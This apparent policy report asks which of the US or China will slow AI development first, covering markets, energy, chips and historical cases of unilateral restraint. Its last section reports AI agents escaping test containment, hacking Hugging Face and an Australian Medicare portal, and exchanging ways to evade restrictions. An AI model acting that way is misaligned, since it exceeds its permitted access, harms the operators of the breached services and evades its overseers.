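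Investors became nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood slightly below its level of 5 November.

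A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, and it can make lenders cautious. The first companies affected are those that rent out computing power. A fund that tracks these companies had lost over 43% in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). But there was no sign yet of a general fall in spending. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue, announced on 17 November, was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Customers may have ordered those chips long before the shares fell, so the figure is a poor guide to spending in 2027.

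The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 large AI data centres around the world, with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026. That should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. If a slump led investors to abandon half of the remaining construction, the final capacity would be a third lower. If compute fell by the same proportion, the slump would delay AI progress by nearly two months, based on IFP's conversion rate. This is a rough estimate, and the real delay would probably be longer, because a slump would also cut research budgets.

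### Electricity, memory and packaging

Electricity could limit American companies even if investors kept funding them. The IEA expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. Data centres will cause about half of the growth in American electricity demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). In Northern Virginia and Texas, developers have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, and the IEA doubts that all of them will be built.

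Power lines take the longest to build. A large data centre or renewable power plant can take one to five years, but new transmission lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site with jet engines, but turbine blades are scarce.

The IEA also reports shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment, and expects them to last for years. Prices for some memory chips have more than doubled, and manufacturers have already sold most of the coming year's output. The agency allowed for these shortages when it forecast that electricity use would double, so it expects them to slow the industry's growth without stopping it. Chinese companies face higher memory prices in addition to the American controls.

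### The two industries compared

The spending figures in the table come from Chan and the chip figures from Feith. The electricity figures are IEA forecasts from July 2025, reported in pv magazine's *Global electricity demand to rise in 2026 as renewables lead, says IEA* (2025).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $650 billion planned by four companies in 2026 | Over $53 billion by Alibaba across three years |
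| AI chips produced in 2026, in B300 equivalents | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei only) |
| Growth in electricity demand in 2026 | Above 2% | 5.7% |

The difference in compute is smaller than the row on chips suggests, because American companies sell many of their chips abroad and Chinese companies add to their own supply by renting and smuggling chips. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total.

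Growth in demand measures available power only indirectly, but it shows how quickly each country is used to expanding its supply. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so growth of 5.7% adds roughly as much electricity as all the world's data centres use. Plentiful, cheap power also makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips, because companies can run more of them.

Waiting times for a grid connection are harder to compare. China probably connects data centres faster, though this is inferred from its policies, not from measured waiting times. Beijing encourages local governments to build computing centres somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities are doing so, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. The Carnegie Endowment finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but that grid capacity, permitting and political opposition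 increasingly constrain them.

China's chip shortage is more serious at present than America's electricity shortage. Chinese laboratories are turning customers away, while the lack of power in the United States mostly threatens data centres planned for the next few years. If "slowing" includes limits that a rival imposes, the Chinese industry has already slowed first, at least compared with what it could do with unlimited chips. A sudden slowdown seems more likely in the United States, where the industry spends much more and investors can change their minds within weeks.

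### What does each government do when its industry weakens?

Beijing usually provides money. Its main semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, began with 138.7 billion yuan. The government added 204 billion in 2019, after the Go-playing program AlphaGo had shown how far foreign AI had come, and 344 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan fund for young AI companies. Less than a year later the government started another venture fund worth 100 billion. Wang concludes that American attempts to curb the industry sped up Chinese spending. Beijing may have planned some of these funds anyway, so the timing alone doesn't establish how much difference the pressure made.

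State money also replaced private money. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, because of tensions with the United States. The 2021 crackdown on technology companies discouraged private investors further. By 2024 the state supplied 82% of new money for venture funds. This support keeps the industry growing but doesn't protect every company in it, as the 80,000 closures show. Beijing can also relax its rules, as it did for generative AI during the slump that the Carnegie Endowment describes.

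Washington has helped its AI industry mostly through rules, and less with public money. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and his administration has delayed the closure of coal plants to supply data centres. The November chip rule exempts subsidiaries of American companies from the new licensing requirements in the five listed countries, giving American cloud companies an advantage there. The January rule on the H200 helped Nvidia sell to China but protected American buyers from shortages.

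Beijing has refused to let its laboratories import H200s, even though they are desperate for chips. This is the closest thing to a counterexample, but it is also a form of support, because it helps Chinese chip makers while hurting the laboratories. UDN reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large Chinese AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor.

China's response to the November rule fits the same pattern. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, while Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, apparently to prevent further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing did not ask its companies to do less. In these cases, competitive pressure led to more support rather than restraint, so it is a poor way to get either government to slow its industry first. The American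 evidence is thinner because Washington has not yet faced a collapse in AI investment.

### Could an unchosen slowdown make regulation easier?

A shortage of chips or electricity makes some rules easier to accept. If a laboratory can't get enough of either for a larger training run, a law against that run has no effect on it for now. Beijing could accept a ceiling of 10^26 operations on training, for example, and still let its companies use five times as much compute as they used for their largest models so far. Such a ceiling would probably restrict American laboratories first, so Washington would have good reason to refuse it.

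A slowdown in one country also changes how risky it is for the other to slow. If the November rule works, Chinese models will fall further behind, and the United States could slow for longer without losing its lead. Trump may not want to use that time, but a later president might. Beijing would feel weaker and would probably be less willing to restrain its own companies.

In the United States, AI spending is 2% of economic output, so any limit on the industry now threatens jobs and pensions, which gives politicians a reason to leave it alone. After a crash, that damage would already have happened, and voters who had lost money might want stricter rules. The government would probably still rescue the industry first, especially if Chinese companies were catching up. Congress bailed out the banks in 2008 but did not pass stricter rules for them until 2010, and a similar delay would be a long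 time in AI.

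## What happened when a country restricted a strategic industry and its rivals did not?

Governments have restricted weapons and strategic industries before without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 and began treating commercial satellites as munitions in 1999. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985, and China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. Their rivals did not promptly follow, but the country that went first seldom lost much that its leaders wanted to keep, because those leaders usually gave up something they thought they could do without.

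### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He said he hoped other countries would follow but did not make the decision depend on it. His government does not seem to have discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

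The United States was probably ahead of the Soviet Union in biological weapons at the time. It had tested them extensively on land and at sea, and its army believed it could carry out a large attack, although its stocks were limited. Soviet biology lagged well behind. But Nixon could not be sure how the two arsenals compared, because the United States had little intelligence on the Soviet programme.

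A review that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, began in May 1969 found little military use for biological weapons. The president's science advisers reported that germs acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and did not keep well. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. Officials also worried about who else might acquire germ weapons, because the CIA had concluded in 1964 that even many poor countries could develop some biological or chemical capability. The danger to the United States from these weapons therefore outweighed their military value.

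Pressure at home pushed in the same direction. About 5,000 scientists had signed a petition for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and open-air nerve agent tests and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea had caused public controversy. Nixon also wanted to look like a peacemaker, though in private he was dismissive of the treaty his decision helped bring about.

In response, Moscow publicly dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. On 5 August 1971 the two governments released identical drafts of a ban on biological weapons, and they signed the treaty in April 1972. But Soviet leaders also responded by secretly deciding, sometime between 1969 and 1971, to build a much larger biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme eventually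 included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them working under the cover of medicine or agriculture.

The Soviet documents on this decision are still secret, so *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reconstructs it mostly from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme. These scientists give much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party leadership would never pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but it fits what the scientists remember of him.

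Nixon's decision may have helped critics of the Soviet germ weapons programme at first. Some officials in the defence ministry already thought the weapons were useless, and the decision gave them another argument. But General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, could reply that the Americans had only moved their work into companies and universities. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was still going. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

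The United States had itself encouraged this suspicion in the late 1960s, when it ran a disinformation campaign to convince Moscow that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their 900-page history, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that Nixon was lying, though Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to want a bigger programme.

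The deception did little harm to the United States. Soviet scientists made more dangerous germs, including plague bacteria that resisted common antibiotics, but they never completed a system to deliver them by long-range missile. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish which country the weapons were meant for. The full size of the programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, so for nearly 20 years the United States had kept to the agreement without knowing how badly the Soviet Union was breaking it.

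### Nuclear tests

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. The halt was to last until January, or longer if the United States stopped too. President Reagan did not stop. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised not to test again until the Americans did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The Americans kept testing, but he extended the halt in May and again in August, then ended it in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during those 19 months.

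The two governments disagreed about who was ahead. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. The Soviet Union had nearly completed a round of modernisation, while the American one had begun only in 1981. But Soviet planners hoped that a limit on tests would hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and other systems for use in space. Both governments saw a halt as a way for one side to hold back the other, much as Chinese newspapers saw the American appeal for pacing in 2026.

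Reagan's officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later, and some in Washington were determined not to be fooled again. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately about his own halt, then announced it publicly the next day, which convinced American officials that he wanted publicity. They rushed out a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, but the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction.

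Gorbachev wanted to improve relations and get arms talks moving, and he had replaced enough senior officials to be able to act alone. But the unmatched halt was hard to defend at home. In August 1986, FBIS Trends (1986), an American government analysis of foreign broadcasts, noted that he was making unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public and might face pressure to resume tests. The halt did revive discussion of testing. In 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of tests.

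A second Soviet halt to nuclear testing worked much better. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without asking for a treaty. About a week later, Gorbachev announced cuts of his own and a new halt to tests. His announcement led members of both American parties to propose a one-year halt to American tests, which Bush signed into law on 2 October 1992. Neither the United States nor Russia has tested a nuclear weapon since. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990.

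Much had changed since 1985. Both countries had finished modernising their long-range weapons, so neither needed tests as badly. The Soviet Union was desperately short of money, and Bush was under pressure to reduce the deficit. Relations were far better after the two governments had worked together during the Gulf War. Bidgood and Revill think all of this mattered, along with the more careful diplomacy. Bush sent an official to brief Gorbachev and then phoned him before speaking on television.

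The halt has lasted over 30 years without a binding treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests never came into force because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration's approach had put the voluntary halt in question. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November a Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if anyone resumed testing, and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a resumption.

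The United States has a selfish reason to continue the halt in nuclear testing. Specialists told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped, and China carried out 45, so a joint halt preserves an American advantage. A joint halt in AI training might do the same, but less reliably, because Chinese companies could still learn from existing American models.

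### The supersonic airliner

In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster. The American government had already paid for much of the research through its military aircraft (Bell, 1974, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*). It then funded Boeing to develop an airliner that would fly faster than sound, and airlines ordered 122.

The United States had dominated the airliner business for two decades, but it was behind on supersonic airliners. The Soviet Tu-144 was the first to fly, and the British and French Concorde broke the sound barrier in October 1969. Boeing had abandoned its original design, whose wings swung back in flight, because it was too heavy and complex. The replacement would probably have made a sonic boom about 40% more intense, which turned more of the public against the project.

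Nixon decided to continue with the supersonic airliner in September 1969, no doubt partly because Concorde was about to demonstrate its performance. The Senate rejected further money on 3 December 1970, according to HistoryLink, and voted 51 to 46 the next year to end the funding. Nixon's remaining arguments were national pride and jobs in a struggling aerospace industry, according to Jalopnik's *President Kennedy's Pursuit For A Supersonic Airliner Was Doomed From The Start*. Opponents objected to the noise, environmental effects and cost, and asked why an aircraft with good commercial prospects needed government money. Boeing would have needed at least another $500 million to fly two prototypes, and it cancelled the project when the funding stopped.

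The cancellation of the American supersonic airliner led to 7,500 layoffs, but America's rivals did worse by continuing. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union only 17 Tu-144s, all with massive subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Air France and British Airways took seven Concordes each for far less than the list price, and the other six Concordes never carried passengers. Both planes had fatal crashes, and no airline flies a supersonic aircraft today.

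Congress does not deserve credit for foreseeing all this. American Heritage argues that the United States escaped a commercial disaster because of mistakes in developing its own aircraft. If Boeing's first design had worked, three senators might well have switched their votes and saved the project. Still, the case shows that a country can exaggerate what it would lose by leaving a race, especially when its main reason to stay is that others are racing.

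People who think AI is a bubble could argue that a country that slowed down would also save a lot of money if large models never earn back what companies spend on them. But supersonic airliners had few customers and depended on the state, while AI companies already have more than a billion users and plenty of private investors. An American government that slowed AI in the hope that it would turn out like Concorde would be taking a very large risk.

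### Satellites

On 15 March 1999, the United States began regulating commercial communications satellites as munitions. Congress had moved them from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's much stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules cover technical information as well as hardware, so a manufacturer could need a licence just to discuss a design with a foreign customer.

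A U.S. Senate hearing on the change confirmed that the motive was national security. American satellite makers had used cheap Chinese rockets and, after some launches failed, had given China technical advice that might also have helped it build better missiles. The United States was far ahead in commercial satellites, and Congress wanted to keep that knowledge from China and did not intend to shrink the American industry.

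European manufacturers did not adopt similar rules. Some sold satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules and chose European ones instead, according to The Space Review.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Space Review reports that the American share of the market fell from 83% before the change to 50% afterwards. A study discussed in *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a fall from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Breaking Defense, citing CSIS, gives a fall from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008. The first two estimates of the share before the change differ by 20 percentage points, almost as much as the whole decline in the study CSIS discusses, so the figures can't all be for the same market.

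It is even harder to say how much of the decline the rules caused. European governments wanted their own space industries anyway, partly to avoid depending on the United States. Worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Satellite Today (2000) suggested that it might be impossible to determine how much of the lost share was due to the stricter controls, but stated that they were certainly hurting the industry.

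The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for the manufacturers, estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the 1999 world market. A loss that large would explain nearly all of the 22-point decline in the study that CSIS discusses, leaving little room for other causes, so the true cost was probably lower. It was still considerable for a rule that Congress had not expected to cost the industry much.

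Undoing the rule took about 15 years. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) examined for Congress the effects of removing satellites from the munitions list. In January 2013, Congress gave the president the power to remove them. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014, though exports to China remained forbidden.

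The satellite case resembles the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the satellite makers lost most of their foreign business to Europe, not to China, the country Congress was worried about. The other suppliers of AI models near the frontier are mainly Chinese, so a similar rule for AI could help China more directly.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. China had 75.5% of the world's mining power in September 2019, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. By April 2021 its share had fallen to 46%, while the American share had risen from 4.1% to 16.8%. China still led, but its share was falling quickly when the government banned mining that June, citing financial risks and the industry's energy use.

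The world's mining power fell immediately, to 57.47 exahashes a second on 27 June (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle). It had almost fully recovered by December, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11. The recovery was fast partly because of how bitcoin pays miners. The network gives out new coins at about the same rate however many computers take part, so when the Chinese machines stopped, every other machine earned more. This gave miners a strong incentive to ship the idle Chinese computers abroad and switch them on again.

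Many of the miners went to the United States, which became the largest mining country, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). The American share grew by less than 13 percentage points in the 19 months before April 2021, then by almost 19 points in the next four months, reaching 35.4% in August 2021. By January 2022 it was 37.84%. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky attracted much of the American business, probably with cheap electricity and friendly laws.

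The ban did not end mining in China. China's reported share of global mining fell to practically zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September, and was 21.11% in January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that miners probably couldn't have rebuilt so much capacity in one month, and that many had instead kept mining through the summer, using virtual private networks to make their computers appear to be elsewhere. If so, the ban cut China's share from 46% to about a fifth, and some of the machines that seemed to be abroad that August were in China. The Cambridge figures end in January 2022, so they don't show whether the underground industry lasted.

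Beijing may have cared more about financial risk than emissions, but its ban on bitcoin mining seems to have failed as climate policy. Research cited by the Cambridge centre suggests the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint because miners moved to places with dirtier electricity. A country that acts alone to restrict an industry can push the harm abroad without reducing it. The main worry about an AI slowdown in one country is likewise that the work would continue under a less careful government.

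AI companies would find it harder to move than bitcoin miners did. A mining computer works anywhere with cheap power, but a frontier laboratory needs a very large data centre and hundreds of scarce researchers. A frontier training run would also be much harder to hide than a few thousand small mining sites, at least from the company's own government. But chips can go to customers abroad, as the mining computers did.

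### The answers side by side

The two Soviet test halts have separate rows because they ended so differently.

| Restriction | Who moved first | Ahead or behind? | Main reasons | Did rivals follow? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Probably ahead | Little military use, protests, fear that the weapons would spread | Moscow signed a treaty but secretly expanded its programme | No |
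| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union | Disputed | Better relations, limits on American weapons | No | Yes, after 19 months |
| Nuclear tests, 1991 | Soviet Union | Behind | Reply to American cuts, lack of money | Yes, in 1992 | No |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | United States | Ahead in airliners, behind on this one | Cost, noise, environment | No | No |
| Satellite exports, 1999 | United States | Ahead | Fear of helping China's missiles | No | Mostly, by 2014 |
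| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | China | Ahead | Financial risk, energy use | No | Not officially, but much mining continued |

### What do the cases have in common?

Leaders mostly gave up things they did not value. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were nearly useless to a country with nuclear ones, most senators thought the airliner was a waste of money, and the Chinese government saw bitcoin as a nuisance. Reagan valued nuclear tests and refused to stop them. The satellite rules are a partial exception, because Congress valued the industry but did not realise how much the rules would cost it. An American or Chinese government could slow its AI industry in the same way, through a security rule that costs the industry much more than anybody expected.

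Domestic concerns such as protests, budgets, noise and financial risk also explain most of these decisions better than anything a rival did or promised. China's crackdown on its internet and tutoring companies had largely domestic causes too. American voters and the worries of Chinese officials therefore matter at least as much as what the two governments say to each other for predicting which country will slow its AI industry first. Some decisions did have foreign motives. Congress restricted satellites because of China, and Gorbachev hoped to change American policy.

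The leading country was the first to impose restrictions on biological weapons, satellites and bitcoin, which gives some support to the idea that restraint is easier for a leader. But these cases don't support the reason given in Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. Nixon came closest when he warned in his speech that biological warfare might cause global epidemics, but the weapons' low value carried more weight in the records of the review. No leading country in these cases gave up something it valued highly because it feared a shared disaster, which is, at least in part, what Amodei is asking the United States to do.

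Congress deserves more attention than it usually gets in predictions about AI. It brought about three of the four American restrictions: the end of the airliner, the satellite rules and the 1992 test halt. Nixon wanted to keep the airliner but could not stop Congress from ending it. Trump's refusal to slow AI is therefore a weaker guide to what the United States will do than Xi's opinion is to what China will do. However, a president can veto a bill, and none of these three restrictions applied to an industry nearly as rich as AI.

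Bidgood and Revill find that countries are more likely to restrain themselves when a weapon has stopped improving. This fits the two superpowers, which had finished modernising their weapons by 1991 but not in 1985. It also loosely fits the supersonic airliner, since Boeing was struggling to make progress with its version. By this reasoning, restraint is less likely now, because AI is improving faster than it was a year ago. A long plateau in AI progress would make a slowdown easier to accept but would also remove much of the reason for one.

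Five cases can't show how often unilateral restraint works. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened afterwards, and a government that considers a restriction and then drops it leaves no case to compare. The count also depends on how the two Soviet test halts are treated. Rivals followed in none of the five cases if the halts are a single case that began in 1985, but in one of six if they are separate.

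Other examples give a different impression. In 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the promise that year. Russia said in 2019 that it would not deploy certain intermediate-range missiles, but other countries did not respond as it wanted, and it later dropped the restriction. One contributor to the study by Bidgood and Revill thinks the restriction slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted.

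### How is AI different?

The most obvious difference is who owns the industry. Nixon could close the biological weapons programme because it belonged to the army, and Congress could end the airliner by refusing to fund it. Boeing's two prototypes needed another $500 million, or about $3.8 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 170 times as much, and most of it did not come from the government. Washington can't stop the AI industry by cutting off its funding. It would have to ban companies from doing something profitable, and they could lobby, sue or move some of their work abroad.

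Private ownership also allows companies to call for restraint or slow down on their own. The heads of several AI companies have asked for a slower pace, and Anthropic has already delayed a training run, whereas no satellite maker asked for the ITAR rules and no bitcoin miner asked for a ban. A government that wanted to restrict AI would have allies inside the industry, which makes the present situation more favourable to restraint than the history suggests. It is unclear how long those allies would support the rules if the rules caused them to lose their lead.

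AI also changes much faster than satellites or biological weapons did. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for nearly 20 years, and the United States took 15 years to undo most of its satellite rules. Neither was disastrous for the United States, because the technologies changed slowly or mattered little. The American lead in AI averages about seven months. If Washington slowed its companies and China secretly carried on, the lead could be gone before American intelligence was sure that China had not slowed. But governments can also correct their mistakes faster. The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic's models after less than three weeks, partly because so many people complained at once.

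Those complaints came from customers and security experts who use the models. Germ weapons had no customers, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. More than a billion people use AI, so a restriction that took away a popular product would anger people immediately. A limit on training new models would be less unpopular at first, since people would keep the ones they already had. Satellites are a better comparison because, like AI, they had both civilian and military uses, and a security rule cost American companies sales they might otherwise have made.

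The biggest difference may be that nobody knows how much military value AI has. In 1969 an American government review concluded, after some debate, that germ weapons had little military value, even though tests had suggested they could work. Anthropic thinks a small lead in AI could soon be decisive, while Jeffrey Ding thinks armed forces will take decades to use it well.

The history of biological weapons suggests how governments behave when they are this uncertain. Nixon gave up an old technology whose limits his advisers understood. At about the same time, Soviet leaders were learning about genetic engineering, a new technology whose military value nobody could yet judge. They were behind, they suspected the Americans of working on it in secret, and their scientists stood to gain from a large programme, so they chose to expand theirs. AI in 2026 has more in common with genetic engineering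 in 1970 than with the weapons Nixon gave up, which is probably the best historical reason to doubt that either government will limit its most capable models first.

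## What events would push either government to act first?

Either government would probably be most likely to restrain its own AI companies after a serious accident at home. The accidents of 2026 led to inquiries in Washington and warnings in Beijing, but neither government limited AI training in response. Job losses and public opinion put more pressure on American politicians than on Chinese ones, while Beijing would worry most about a threat to the Communist Party's control.

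### Accidents and attacks

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the first American response was mild. The White House was monitoring the incident as of 23 July (Revell 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry on 9 September (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). By then both companies had largely resumed the training they had paused.

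Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, almost ten weeks after the first White House response. Altman declined to appear, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its own society.

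The US government had acted much faster in June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Those controls are of little use against an accident inside a laboratory, and the July breach didn't do enough harm to make officials look for another way to intervene.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

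In November, within about two months of the public disclosure of the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so a government can react strongly to an accident that does little damage.

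This was a change of direction, because Australia had abandoned its plan for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. Ministers had already begun to call for tighter regulation before they disclosed the breach, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), so the breach was not the only cause. Australia also has little to lose by going first. It has no leading laboratory, so its rules would fall mainly on American companies, and the planned laws do not limit training. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly accidents change politics than of what the United States or China would do.

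Chinese officials took the American accidents seriously but did not treat them as a reason to restrain Chinese companies. In September the Ministry of State Security published a warning about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website and used it to exchange ways of evading restrictions. The ministry called for stronger safeguards and criticised the slow disclosure, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* found that the science ministry's newspaper covered the Hugging Face breach in neutral, technical language and proposed no policy. Other state outlets celebrated Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate it.

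Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom ChinaTalk cites, argues that China will take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control and sees a rushed American model as the greater danger. If so, American accidents would reinforce that belief and may even delay Chinese action. An accident with a Chinese model inside China would be much harder to dismiss, and officials could order the company to stop within days, perhaps without telling the public.

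The country where an AI accident happens would probably act first. An accident is more likely in the United States, because its laboratories run the most capable agents and have disclosed most of the known incidents. It would probably have to kill people or shut down something people depend on before Washington acted despite its fear of China.

A deliberate attack is less likely to slow training. At the Senate hearing, an executive from the security company Dragos described a failed AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility. If such an attack succeeded, a government could restrict who may use the model, as Washington did in June, while the laboratory kept working on the next one. If the attacker were the rival government, the public and the armed forces would probably soon demand better AI.

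### Threats to political control

President Xi has spoken about loss of control more clearly than Trump has. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation MIRI quotes. The text on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website calls for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

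China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security among the hazards that officials should prepare for. The plan grades emergencies by severity and puts more senior authorities in charge of the worse ones. This could help Beijing respond quickly to an AI accident, but the plan sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before a laboratory has to stop training it.

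Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed account of what worries the leadership. His article appeared in a magazine managed by the CAC on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. It lists six main risks, starting with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen feared that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not say anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

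Most of these dangers come from foreigners or from people misusing AI, so slowing Chinese laboratories would do little about them. It could even make the hacking threat worse, since China would have weaker models for its own defence. Chen's article treats AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). Chen wanted a risk control system soon because the technology is outpacing existing laws, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But his ministry neither asked Chinese companies to slow down nor warned of human extinction, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Antena 3's Romanian article *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”*.

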